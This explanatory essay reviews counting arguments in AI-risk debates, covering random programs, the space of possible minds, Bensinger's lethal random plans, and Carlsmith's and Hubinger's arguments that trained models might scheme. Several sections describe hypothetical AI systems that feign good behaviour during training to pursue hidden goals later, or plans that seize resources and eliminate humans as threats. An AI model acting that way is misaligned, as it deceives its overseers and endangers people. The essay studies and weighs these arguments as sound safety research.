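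A commenter replies that this only moves the problem to the choice of sample space. There may be many candidates, but friendly goals occupy a tiny share of almost all of them, unless someone builds very specific information into the space. The commenter imagines an enormous neural network whose parameters each have a fixed number of bits. Some parameter settings would make it superintelligent, and a vanishingly small fraction of those would also make it friendly. Drawing the parameters uniformly at random is much like drawing a fixed-length program.

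The author's claim is too strong if it means that we can say nothing without knowing the process. The methods in the table give different answers for the triangle, but under all of them a chord is unlikely to be longer than 99.9 per cent of the diameter. Their probabilities for this differ by a factor of more than 20, so we can't give a single figure. Someone who knew only that the process was one of the three could still sensibly bet against such a chord.

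However, a simple example overturns the verdict. If one draws the chord by folding a paper disc in half, the crease is always a diameter. This process is as easy to describe as the other three, and nobody would call it contrived. The author makes a similar point about biology. Among DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny share might produce legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. The author adds that we don't know how hard it is to create a selection process that reliably produces AI that doesn't kill us.

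The commenter's claim can be made precise. Suppose a target covers a share f of any list of outcomes, and we assign any fixed set of probabilities to the outcomes in every possible order. The target's average probability across these orders is f, so at most a share f/p of them can give it a probability of p or more. If the target covers 2^-100 of the list, at most one order in 2^99 gives it a probability of at least 1/2. Finding such an order takes about 99 bits of information about the target.

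The author calls the commenter's reply a counting argument about counting arguments, and this calculation supports that description, since it weights all orders equally and starts from a list that somebody had to choose. It shows that a process that favours the target must be unusual among all possible processes, but not that it is unusual among those that engineers or evolution would use, which are not a uniform sample.

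The author and the commenter disagree less than they first appear to. The author accepts that counting arguments provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how people train AI. The commenter thinks nearly all the work is in finding out how training changes the starting odds. In an example with made-up figures, the commenter starts with astronomical odds against a random network being friendly and ends near even odds after training. Such a calculation depends far more on the estimated effect of training than on the count.

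They also disagree about whether ignorance should be expressed as a probability. The author is drawn to Knightian uncertainty, which doesn't reduce to a single probability. The commenter offers an imaginary bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence spares humanity and costs one cent if it doesn't. Anyone who accepts, the commenter argues, must have a probability in mind. But accepting shows only that the person puts the chance of survival above about one in 100 billion. Someone could accept this bet and refuse one at even odds while having only a range of probabilities in mind.

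### Relative to what?

The commenter's phrase "very specific information" needs a standard of comparison, because the number of bits a target requires depends on what is already available. Conditional complexity, written K(x|y), measures this as the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine also receives y. The million coin tosses in Müller's example need about a million bits on their own, but if the machine receives a library of 1,024 strings that includes them, the program needs only ten bits for their position, plus a fixed instruction to look them up.

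The same is true of ordinary programming. If a sorting routine takes 500 bits to write in a bare language and ten bits to call from a library, adding the library makes random programs that sort about 2^490 times as common. The next section covers an argument in which the AI researcher Nate Soares also asks "relative to what?"

Access to a library y can shorten the description of x by at most about K(y) bits. One way to describe x is to describe y first and then use y to describe x, so K(x) is at most K(y) + K(x|y), plus a constant. If x needs a million bits and y needs only 1,000, then x still needs at least about 999,000 bits once y is available. Even a large library saves nothing if it has no bearing on x. Building y into the language gives a new language whose translator is about K(y) bits long, so the constant in the invariance theorem can be as large as the amount of information that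 one language contains and the other lacks.

Data can therefore supply the 99 bits in the calculation above, or many more, without anyone writing the target into the sample space by hand. But the same data may shorten the descriptions of rival programs too. Suppose a program that does what we want takes 500 bits in a bare language and an unwanted rival takes 300, so the odds against the wanted program are 2^200 to 1. If the data reduce these lengths to 50 and 40 bits, the odds against the wanted program fall to 2^10 to 1, or about 1,000 to 1. If the data reduce them to 40 and 50 bits instead, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

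## Why do arguments about AI start from random programs?

Writers on AI use random programs as stand-ins for AI systems whose goals nobody has specified. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the size of the space of programs to argue that almost any kind of mind is possible. Rob Bensinger used a random plan to argue that some tasks are dangerous whoever carries them out. Ronny Fernandez and Nate Soares discussed how likely a random program would be to share human values. These arguments rely on different premises, so refuting one may not refute the others.

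### Minds of up to a trillion bits

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in 2008 that asking what AIs will do is a trick question. He argued that we can generalise about humans because they share one brain architecture, but "artificial intelligence" covers a far larger range of possible minds. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

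To show how large the range is, Yudkowsky considered every mind that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There are about 2^trillion such specifications.
2. A claim that every mind does something is false if a single mind is an exception, so it has 2^trillion chances to fail.
3. A claim that at least one mind does something has 2^trillion chances to be true.
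4. We should therefore distrust claims that all minds, or no minds, behave in a certain way.

A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, and 2^trillion has about 301 billion digits. That number overstates the variety of minds, because most strings of that length aren't minds and padding gives the simpler minds vast numbers of copies. The programs also aren't independent chances for a generalization to fail, since a single proof shows that none of them can solve the halting problem. Yudkowsky's advice allows for such proofs, because he wanted people to work out what follows from a mind's particular makeup instead of imagining what they would do in its place.

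This argument doesn't depend on a random draw, because one example is enough to show that a kind of mind is possible, even if it is a single string among 2^trillion that nobody would ever pick by chance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis is a similar claim, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Neither argument shows how common such minds are.

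In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges grants that the 2008 essay might only have been about what is possible, but argues that Yudkowsky later treated the space as something we draw from. In 2013, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, no matter how people train it. Gyges thinks this phrase makes sense only as a comparison between the sizes of two spaces.

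That seems too strong, since someone could reach a tiny probability by arguing about how training works. The 2013 sentence also describes only what would happen if the utility function were random. Applying it to real systems requires the further assumption that training picks goals in a way that has little to do with what people want. Gyges is right that the size of the space can't justify this assumption.

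### A random plan that works

Bensinger's argument does involve a draw. It appears in a list of reasons for worry from 2023, MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. A plan, for Bensinger, is a sequence of actions that pushes the world towards some state that is hard to reach. Suppose we draw one at random from all the plans that someone could write in an existing formal language, weighted by length. All we know about it is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as inventing a way to run copies of human brains at high speed on computers. Bensinger expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, for these reasons:

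1. The goal is so hard that a successful plan usually involves gaining knowledge and abilities that would also be enough for many dangerous things.
2. A plan is more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats, almost whatever its goal is.
3. Human bodies, and the food, water and air that people need, are resources. People are also potential threats, because they could build a rival AI.

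If the formal language marks where each plan ends, this is equivalent to a uniform prior over plans padded to a fixed length, with success as the output property.

The plan is drawn at random so that no planner's motives can explain the danger. Bensinger argues that if most successful plans are lethal, the danger is "in the task itself". Many people suppose instead that an AI would be dangerous because of something mysterious about agents or self-awareness.

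One commenter doubts that lethal plans would have most of the weight. Gathering resources makes a plan more likely to succeed, but the extra steps also make it longer. Suppose a modest plan has a 10 per cent chance of working, and adding a takeover raises this to 90 per cent. Considering only cases where the plan succeeds multiplies the takeover plan's weight relative to the modest plan's by nine. But each extra bit halves its weight, so the takeover plan has less weight than the modest one if the takeover adds more than about three bits to the description.

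A defender could answer that including a takeover may not make a plan any longer, and may even make it shorter. A short plan might be to build a powerful optimiser and give it the goal, in which case the takeover follows without the plan having to specify it. Abundant resources might also make up for mistakes. If the modest plan has to get 40 bits of detail right and the takeover works whatever those bits are, the takeover's probability gains a factor of 2^40, about a trillion. The comparison then depends on the relative lengths of plans that nobody can write out. Bensinger's three reasons make it plausible that many successful plans are lethal, but they don't show that a draw weighted by length would usually pick a lethal one.

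The same commenter points out that a real AI might take the first plan that seems good enough instead of looking for the one most likely to succeed. Its choice would then depend on the order in which it searched.

### From random plans to trained systems

To reach a conclusion about AI, Bensinger adds the premise that current machine learning is on track to produce systems more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilisation of humans as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann. Bensinger concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. The main point is that we trust ambitious plans in ordinary life because they are weak or because human brains produced them, and Bensinger argues that neither reason will hold for powerful AI.

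Quintin Pope, who wrote the critique of counting arguments with Belrose, questions this step in the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which makes repeated small adjustments to the parameters to reduce the network's errors on examples. Pope asks why a prior over plans in a formal language should describe this process, and why it should describe it any better than it describes human learning. We can describe any learning process as a random draw from some prior, so we can't infer anything about the results from that description alone.

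A defender replies that it is enough for the two processes to differ. If an AI's learning favours different plans from ours, we may not need to know exactly how it differs, because an arbitrary bias is unlikely to favour the plans people would choose. Pope answers that people's learning biases also differ without making them all hostile to one another, and that training on human data gives networks somewhat human-like biases.

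Another defender suggests restating the argument without the random plan. In this version, human plans have special features that come from human biology and culture. Large neural networks will lack these features, so their plans will differ from ours by much more than any two people's plans differ from each other. This version is easier to assess because it is about actual networks. The earlier reply relied on the word "arbitrary", which brings back a uniform draw, this time over learning biases.

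The main dispute is then over how different the networks are. One commenter describes language models as "extremely human" because they learn from much the same data as people do, with similar training objectives. A critic replies that by this reasoning AIXI, an ideal agent, would be human too, since it would also learn from data about our world and try to predict it. The first commenter answers that a perfect predictor would in effect recreate human brains in order to predict human text. But a system could contain an accurate model of people without using it for human purposes. Bensinger makes this point about imitation in general, arguing that something can model clouds well without being a cloud.

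Another commenter argues that if we ask a predictor how a human would carry out a task and then follow the answer, we are sampling from predicted human plans, not from all plans that would work. Bensinger would have to show separately that those human plans are dangerous. The objection is strongest for tasks that people could plausibly do themselves, because there may be few human plans to predict for a superhuman task.

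### Ignorance about the future

Bensinger also quotes a conversation in which Yudkowsky suggests that the less we trust arguments about the future, the more we should expect the Solar System to end up in a "randomized configuration", and almost no such configurations contain humans. Yudkowsky offers this as an aid to intuition, not as a fully valid argument.

A uniform draw over outputs leaves no room for learning from experience. Nearly all arrangements of the Solar System's atoms contain no planets, so reasoning this way would lead us to expect no planets next year. Typical programs that fit everything observed so far might still predict that powerful AI kills everyone, but only through some account of how AI works.

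Aryeh Englander, the other person in the conversation, objects that someone unsure which theory is right should also take seriously the theories on which the risk is low. Yudkowsky replies that every hard problem attracts optimists who don't see the difficulties, so their presence isn't evidence of safety. This is a reason to give some theories little weight, but not to spread the remaining probability evenly over arrangements of atoms.

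### Ten thousand bits of human values

Fernandez and Soares use random programs to set starting odds. In a published chat, Fernandez says that he used to put the chance of "alignment by default" at about 2^-10000. Alignment means that an AI system has the goals people want it to have, and "by default" means without anyone trying to bring this about. Soares took the reasoning to be:

1. It takes about 10,000 bits to specify human values.
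2. A random program meets a specification of k bits with a probability of about 2^-k.
3. A random program therefore has human values with a probability of about 2^-10000, or one in 10^3010.

Ten thousand bits is only 1,250 characters of plain text. Most random programs do almost nothing, so 2^-10000 makes more sense as a share of the programs capable enough to have goals. If separate bits specify a program's abilities and its values, restricting the draw to capable programs doesn't change that figure.

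A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* makes the same conversion from bits to odds. If we drew AIXI's goal at random, weighted by length, the commenter would bet 999,999 to 1 that the goal wouldn't be to build anime cat-girls. Those odds correspond to a goal that takes about 20 bits to specify. Under this weighting, any particular elaborate goal is improbable, whether or not people would like it.

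Soares disagrees with the first premise because it counts the bits needed to specify human values relative to the wrong thing. Fernandez had in mind a search over Python programs, where the 10,000 bits would come on top of the standard library. For a trained system, the relevant number is how many bits human values take given the training observations. If the observations supplied 9,900 of the 10,000 bits, the remaining 100 would give a probability of 2^-100, about 10^2980 times as large as 2^-10,000.

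Soares guessed that at least 100 bits would remain. He could think of so many ways to perform well on tasks that there might be at least 33 settings, each with at least ten possible values, that must all be right for an AI to do something valuable with the stars. With ten values each, 33 settings have 10^33 combinations, or about 2^110. If only one combination is right and all are equally probable, the chance of getting it is one in 10^33.

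The multiplication assumes that each setting is an independent draw with a one in ten chance of being right. The table varies that chance but still assumes 33 independent settings.

| Chance that each setting is right | Chance that all 33 are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10^33 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 8.6 billion |
| 9 in 10 | 3% |
| 99 in 100 | 72% |

The result therefore depends far more on how training influences each setting than on how many settings there are. It depends just as much on whether the settings are independent. If there were a one in 1,000 chance that a common cause made every setting correct, the overall probability would be at least one in 1,000, however many settings there were.

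Soares makes this point himself. He says the chance of some correlation between the settings is greater than 2^-100, and so is the chance that he is wrong about the biases of gradient descent. He was also describing a model that performs well on some task when nobody has attempted alignment, and he says that any attempt by humans takes us into "a whole new regime". His betting odds would be nowhere near as extreme as 2^-100, he says, and he doubts that Fernandez's would ever be near 2^-10000. He had wanted to find out whether he and Fernandez disagreed about how possible programs, weighted by length, compare with possible trained models, weighted by how easily gradient descent reaches them.

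A critic in the comments objected that nobody should ever have to revise a probability by thousands of orders of magnitude, and that anyone who does should distrust the method that produced it. Another commenter defended the figure as the result of one model, calculated without allowing for the possibility that the model is wrong. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong, and alignment by default has a 10 per cent chance in that case, the overall probability of alignment by default is at least 0.1 per cent, whether the model gives 2^-100 or 2^-10000. The defence seems fair, but it means that the exponent has almost no effect on anyone's overall estimate of the risk.

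### Programs that speak English

Training can produce behavior that is rare among possible programs. Zack Davis raises this objection to arguments from rarity in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia points out that almost no programs speak fluent English or produce photorealistic images, yet developers trained the language model GPT-4 and the image generator Midjourney to do so. She sees no theoretical barrier to a program learning from data to be a good person or an obedient servant in the same way.

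Simplicia's clearest example is modular arithmetic, or addition on a clock face. Researchers trained a small network on some of the possible sums, and it learned a method that also gave the right answers to the rest. A function chosen at random from all those that fit the training sums would almost certainly get some of the rest wrong. On a clock with seven hours there are 49 sums. If training covers 30 of them, 7^19 functions fit, about 10^16, and only one is right on all of the other 19 sums.

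Soares's correction explains why the English example doesn't contradict a count of only the bits a program needs beyond what the data provides. A program that speaks English takes a great many bits to specify on its own, but few given an enormous collection of English text. The objection therefore rules out applying the figure of 2^-10000 to trained systems, but it doesn't show how many bits human values take given the same text.

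Doomimir thinks too many programs fit the training data. Modular arithmetic has one solution, but messier tasks don't, and a network may behave strangely on inputs that it treats as ordinary but we wouldn't. The people who rate an AI's answers also make mistakes, so an AI that learns to predict what they will approve of can score better than one that does what they want. The data might then shorten the description of the unwanted program more than that of the wanted one.

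Simplicia answers that even messy tasks can have solutions that training finds repeatedly. Word2vec and FastText both represent English words as lists of numbers. They came from different code and different data, and their numbers look completely different. But if one describes each word by its similarity to a few reference words, the two sets look very much alike. This is good evidence that the data determine a lot about what a system learns about language, but weaker evidence about goals, which neither system has in any obvious sense.

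Another of her examples is more directly about goals. An agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of a video game level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent might still go to that edge. Putting the coin in a random place in a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. Countless other rules would have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned the intended one. Doomimir asks whether anyone could have predicted the failure, since with a sufficiently powerful system there might be no second attempt.

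In a separate discussion, a critic asks what counting programs adds once we weight them by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads in 600 of 1,000 tosses, almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. A defender replies that we can count and weight at the same time, and that under every reasonable weighting, most goals that fit the training differ from what we want. The critic then asks why the same argument wouldn't also rule out image classifiers and helpful assistants. The defender needs to explain why the weighting favors the results we want for those systems but not for goals. Doomimir's point about raters could explain this, but it is about how people train AI and doesn't follow from counting programs.

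### The comparison with proteins

Gyges compares arguments like Yudkowsky's to a common creationist argument. Creationists estimate that only a tiny share of possible protein sequences work, perhaps one in 10^77, and conclude that evolution could never have found a working one. They leave out that selection keeps small improvements and that working proteins resemble other working proteins. For example, the proteins that let us see red and green are about 96 per cent alike.

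Specifying a protein of 350 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, takes about 1,500 bits from scratch, but only about 140 if we already have a similar protein that differs in 14 places. One random guess would still have almost no chance of getting all 14 right. But there are only 6,650 ways to change one amino acid, so if each correct change helped on its own, random changes would need at most about 93,000 trials on average to find all 14. As with Langdon's circuits, we can learn little from how rare something is about how hard it is to find step by step.

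Gyges argues that AI developers also start their search from what they already have, which is human data and existing systems they can study, and that they could never reach most of the minds in Yudkowsky's space. Pope replied to Yudkowsky similarly. According to a summary of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope expects real AI systems to occupy only a small part of the space of minds, as humans do, partly because they learn from human writing.

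The comparison is a good reply to anyone who infers from rarity alone that training can't produce an AI with good goals, but a weaker one to other arguments that use random programs. Bensinger draws only from plans that succeed, so showing that a search can find such plans doesn't answer that argument. Gyges adds in a note that a length-weighted prior puts most of its weight on simple programs, which breaks the symmetry that counting arguments need. But Bensinger's draw is also length-weighted, and the question is whether the simple plans that succeed are safe.

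Proteins also differ from AI goals in what selection tests. Natural selection finds working proteins because an organism whose proteins fail tends to leave fewer descendants. Training selects for behaviour on the training examples, where two systems with different goals may behave identically. Gyges doesn't claim that AI is inherently safe, and accepts that developers could go badly wrong if they misjudged how far a step had taken them or how well they understood their existing systems. The defenders worry that developers can't work out a system's goal from its good behaviour in training, especially if it behaves well in order to pursue another goal later.

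## Do counts of programs show that trained AI systems would scheme?

Counts of programs don't show that trained AI systems would scheme. People have tried to estimate the probability of scheming by counting because a schemer behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later, so its good behaviour can't reveal those goals. Counting the functions that fit a network's training data gives testably false predictions about networks. Counting programs avoids that error, but the result depends on how many bits it takes to specify various goals, which nobody has measured.

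### Carlsmith's two arguments

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, set out the best-known counting argument in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). Developers train a model by scoring its work on episodes, such as single tasks, and adjusting it to increase that score, called the reward. Suppose a model cares about something beyond the current episode, such as how much hydrogen the universe will eventually contain. If it understands that training would change its goals if it scored low, it has a reason to score well now. A model that cared about the amount of gold instead would have the same reason.

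Carlsmith divides the models that could get high reward into four classes:

- Training saints pursue the goal that the developers specified.
- Misgeneralised models pursue a different goal that happens to earn full reward in training, without aiming at reward.
- Reward seekers want reward on the current episode.
- Schemers seek reward as a means to something beyond the episode.

The strict counting argument, as *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* quotes it, has four steps:

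1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to get high reward.
2. Schemers can have a very wide range of goals and still get high reward.
3. In this sense, "more" of the models that get high reward are schemers.
4. Other things equal, we should expect gradient descent to select a schemer.

Carlsmith prefers a weaker version, the hazy counting argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer with high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training wouldn't select a schemer. Carlsmith admits that this isn't especially principled.

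Both versions of the counting argument start from a model that already has goals and understands its situation, and leave out how training produces that model. Carlsmith also discusses two arguments based on the path training takes, so refuting the counting arguments would still leave other reasons to expect scheming.

### Adding four-digit numbers

Belrose and Pope reply with a parody that replaces scheming with overfitting, which means fitting the training examples but failing on new ones. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new examples, so there are "more" networks that overfit. By the same reasoning, gradient descent should select one of them.

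Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10^8 pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^(10^8) functions from pairs to sums, a number with about 430 million digits. Fixing the answers to the 992 training problems leaves 19,999^(10^8 - 992) functions. A function drawn uniformly from this set would get about 5,000 of the remaining 99,999,008 problems right. The probability that it would get at least half of them right is roughly one in 10^185,000,000, yet trained networks do generalise to new sums.

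Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks got almost every training example right but scored below 53 per cent on new ones, where guessing would give 50. Many of them had parameters close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5 per cent, so ordinary training could have ended at one of these bad solutions but didn't.

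The parody shows that training does not draw uniformly from the functions that fit. Carlsmith answers that the hazy argument never assumed it did. In his analogy, Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing nothing else, we should assign a high probability to a Chinese restaurant. We then learn that last week Bob had a choice of 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and he played golf. Carlsmith doubts that this should change our estimate of where he ate by much.

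One failed count weakens the next without making it worthless. Suppose we start with even odds that Bob picks at random from all the venues or first picks a type of venue at random. The probability of a Chinese restaurant is then 62 per cent. Golf is 3.7 times as probable if he picks a type first, so learning that he went golfing lowers the probability of a Chinese restaurant to 46 per cent. In the addition example, the failure was extreme enough to leave no weight on a uniform draw over functions, so anyone who still expects schemers has to rely on some other account of what training prefers.

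Belrose and Pope think the evidence about these preferences counts against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it detects a subtle sign that it could succeed. They put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Carlsmith replies that a schemer is consistent in another sense, since it pursues the same goal during and after training. Whether training favours smoothness in behaviour or in goals is an empirical question, and Carlsmith accepts that good evidence about it would quickly outweigh any count.

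### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objects that Belrose and Pope counted functions when they should have counted programs. Only one function gives the correct sum for every pair of numbers, but a great many programs compute it, because the bits that an addition routine doesn't use can take any value.

In the addition example, each answer takes about 14.3 bits to store, so a program that memorises the 992 answers needs more than 14,000 bits for them. Suppose an addition routine takes 500 bits. Among programs of any fixed length long enough to hold either, those that begin with the routine outnumber those that begin with the table by more than 2^13,000 to 1, whatever the table programs do with their remaining bits. By this count, the overwhelming majority of programs that fit the examples generalise, as the earlier comparison between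 a rule and a table would suggest.

Hubinger concludes that the parody does not undermine arguments that count programs. He also says that the absence of overfitting is the whole reason to expect deception. If training prefers simple patterns that account for a lot of data, behaving well until misbehavior is advantageous might be such a pattern.

Hubinger compares schemers with aligned models by dividing a model into a world model, a search procedure and an objective. He assumes the first two take the same number of bits in both kinds of model, so only the objectives differ. The simplest aligned objective takes *a* bits. Having any long-term objective takes *l* bits, and specifying which one takes further bits.

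An aligned model must get all a bits right, so aligned models have a share of 2^-a. A schemer must get only the first l bits right. If every continuation gives some long-term objective that would lead to scheming, schemers have a share of 2^-l. The ratio of schemers to aligned models is then

2^-l / 2^-a = 2^(a - l).

With l = 20 and a = 30, the ratio is 2^10, or 1,024 schemers to each aligned model. With l = 20 and a = 15, it is 2^-5, so aligned models are 32 times as common as schemers. These values are invented, and changing a by 15 bits reverses the conclusion. Hubinger acknowledges that one could dispute whether l is less than a, and claims only that the argument is sound if l is less than a.

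### The share of continuations that work

The calculation also assumes that the bits after the first l don't matter. Let f be the share of continuations that yield a working objective, one that the model could act on and that would give it a reason to scheme. Without that assumption, the ratio becomes f × 2^(a - l).

| Bits for an aligned objective (a) | Bits for any long-term objective (l) | Share of continuations that work (f) | Schemers to aligned models |
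|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 15 | 20 | 1 | 1 to 32 |
| 30 | 20 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 to 1 |
| 30 | 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 to 1,024 |

The size of f depends on how the model stores its objective. If the remaining bits are a number that refers to a concept already in the world model, then every continuation refers to some concept, and f is the share of concepts that make a goal worth scheming for, which might be large. If the remaining bits are a program for scoring outcomes, f could be tiny, because most random programs do very little, and a model that gave every future the same score would have no reason to scheme.

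Hubinger's comparison also leaves out two of Carlsmith's four classes. One commenter pointed out that many objectives might be highly correlated with reward without being either aligned or long-term, and that some of them might be safe enough in practice. Suppose there are 1,000 such objectives of 30 bits each. Their combined share is about 2^-20, the same as the schemers' share in the first row of the table. The commenter noted that having multiple objectives changes the result only by a constant factor, but in this example that factor cancels the schemers' advantage. Hubinger agreed that richer assumptions complicate the situation, and defended the simple model as a guard against muddled reasoning.

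The assumption that schemers need no extra machinery is also doubtful. A schemer has to work out why reward is useful and when to stop cooperating, and Carlsmith suggests this might require additional parameters. If this reasoning took ten more bits, the advantage in the first row would disappear.

Carlsmith also estimates how much simpler a schemer's goal could be. Any advanced model will have to understand concepts such as honesty and reward, so a schemer's goal could save parameters only by pointing to a simpler concept. If the world model contains 2^50 concepts, the average pointer needs no more than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, choosing the simplest goal over an average one saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith considers this advantage very small.

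In Hubinger's count, however, making a goal 50 bits shorter multiplies the number of programs that have it by 2^50, or about 10^15. This is compatible with the other estimate, which measures how much of the model's capacity the saving frees. If training favours simplicity because spare parameters improve the score, saving 50 parameters makes a negligible difference. If training instead resembles a draw from all the programs that fit, it will almost certainly produce one with the shorter goal.

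Carlsmith points out that the second possibility leads to a strange prediction. If simplicity dominates and the route through training doesn't matter, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of getting as much hydrogen as possible, merely because that is the easiest long-term goal to specify. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction. People who describe schemers usually imagine goals connected to training, such as getting gold over all time. But if concepts that are prominent in training are also easier to turn into goals, the intended goal and reward itself should benefit, since training makes both prominent.

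### Does a model have a separate objective?

Hubinger's model requires an objective that can be changed without changing anything else. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce one, because a network trained as a whole for one job usually does better than one assembled from reusable parts. In their view, a network learns habits of behaviour, which people afterwards describe as a goal.

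They imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate many possible plans for an operation, scores each one for the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. If it considered vastly more plans, it would probably find ones that fool the scorer, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate. It probably wouldn't start blackmailing patients, even though one could say that its objective is to avoid lawsuits.

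Carlsmith answers that people do have goals in a stronger sense. For example, wanting to be in New York explains why someone buys a plane ticket there. If future models plan like this, there are at least goals to count; otherwise, both a and l are undefined. The planner is a good example of a component that looks like a goal but doesn't govern the whole system, though it doesn't show that every system will be like that.

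### Does training search programs of one size?

Belrose also denies that Hubinger's framework applies to neural networks. Training adjusts the parameters of a circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time. It doesn't search over Turing machines or circuits of different lengths, so Belrose considers Solomonoff's prior, speed priors and priors over circuit size irrelevant. Hubinger replied that restricting the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size was trivially easy, and that he usually does this. Belrose asked which formalism he meant, and requested an example in which all the programs or circuits had the same size.

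When n bits are drawn uniformly on a self-delimiting machine, the bits after a program's core are padding, and each core gets the same share as it would under a length penalty. Hubinger's ratio is therefore the same at every length that can hold the programs. Belrose's fixed running time doesn't change this much, because discarding every program that hasn't finished after some number of steps leaves the relative shares of the remaining cores the same.

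Belrose objects to calling the length-weighted prior "indifferent", because it gives exponentially more weight to short programs. Hubinger answers that the weighting follows from treating 0 and 1 as equally probable at every bit. Both descriptions are accurate, but the uniform draw produces the weighting only on a machine that ignores unused bits, so choosing that machine is a substantive assumption.

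Fixing the size matters more for circuits than for programs, because adding randomly wired gates can shrink the share of circuits that behave like a given small one. A neural network is a kind of circuit, so Belrose's objection is stronger for neural networks.

Networks do have some padding. Suppose a unit has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, each stored in eight bits. Setting the outgoing weight to zero fixes eight bits and switches the unit off, so the incoming weights can take any of 2^80 combinations without changing what the network does. This gives functions that need few units an advantage, but it doesn't show that a goal that takes 20 bits to write in a programming language needs fewer units than one that takes 30. Hubinger is right that a preference for simplicity can survive when every candidate has the same size. But the values of a and l for a programming language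 don't simply carry over to a network, and the construction for programs doesn't meet Belrose's request for circuits.

### Counting parameter settings

If training chooses parameters, one could count parameter settings instead of programs. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), an essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner, argues that a repaired counting argument would have to estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming. That requires knowing both which behaviours fit the data and how many parameter settings produce each one.

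The architecture's symmetries complicate the count. If a layer has 40 hidden units that all do different things, they can be rearranged, along with their connections, in 40! ways (about 8 × 10^47) without changing the function. This factor cancels in a comparison of two functions that both use 40 different units, but not if one of them uses several identical units, because swapping identical units gives the same setting.

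Hubinger says he would be happy to count parameter settings, but that nobody understands the parameter space well enough to do it effectively. Turner concludes that Hubinger's arguments can't really have been about parameters. If they were about Solomonoff's prior, Turner considers them even weaker than counting functions, which at least concerns neural networks. That last judgement seems too harsh, since counting functions predicts that networks never generalise, while counting programs correctly predicts that they often do. However, this correct prediction is weak evidence for what counting programs implies about schemers, because many other accounts of training also predict generalisation.

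Belrose suggests a different measure, the distribution from which engineers draw a network's starting parameters. Because this distribution is known, the argument would not need a principle of indifference. Researchers would still have to find out which parameter settings produce schemers, and whether gradient descent reaches those settings in proportion to their volume.

Turner's conclusion is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Turner argues that the counts provide almost no evidence that models trained to predict text and then given a modest amount of training on human feedback will become schemers. When a commenter asked about models trained for a very long time on the outcomes of their actions, Turner agreed that such training could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce agency.

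### Is the simplest function that fits misaligned?

The same dispute resumed in 2025 under the announcement of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A supporter of the book had written an essay that used a teal shape to represent the training data and black shapes to represent possible AIs. In the analogy, many different black shapes pass the test defined by the teal shape, but most of them don't resemble what the programmers had in mind.

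Zack Davis, who wrote the dialogue between Simplicia and Doomimir, agreed that superintelligence is terrifying but called this a naive counting argument. Many parameter settings pass the test, but nearly all of them may compute similar functions, because simple functions take up much more of the parameter space. If so, the number of black shapes doesn't matter, and the argument's author has to explain why the simplest function that fits the data would be misaligned.

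The essay's author replied that a bias towards simple functions exists but is too weak to remove the problem, and that the only sane starting assumption is that we don't know how to choose the right data. A colleague added that data may contain regularities people can't see. The simplest function that fits them could then look bizarre to us, and developers would still get a system they hadn't intended.

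Davis accepts that this can happen. Image classifiers often make mistakes that seem absurd to people, and Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that many of these mistakes come from patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the labels. Davis considers this a separate problem, though. If many unrelated AIs fit the data, two training runs could produce very different systems, whereas a hidden pattern in the data should produce the same unwanted behaviour in both runs, and researchers could study it in advance.

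The book leans towards the first view, suggesting that a powerful AI's preferences might be chaotic enough to differ between two attempts. Davis cited evidence for the second. Draxler and colleagues (2018) found that separate training runs can end at solutions connected by a path along which the network's error stays low. Moschella and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on different data can learn such similar internal representations that one can use another's without further training. These results are good evidence about the networks studied, most of which had no long-term goals, but they don't settle whether the goals of a system trained by trial and error are equally repeatable.

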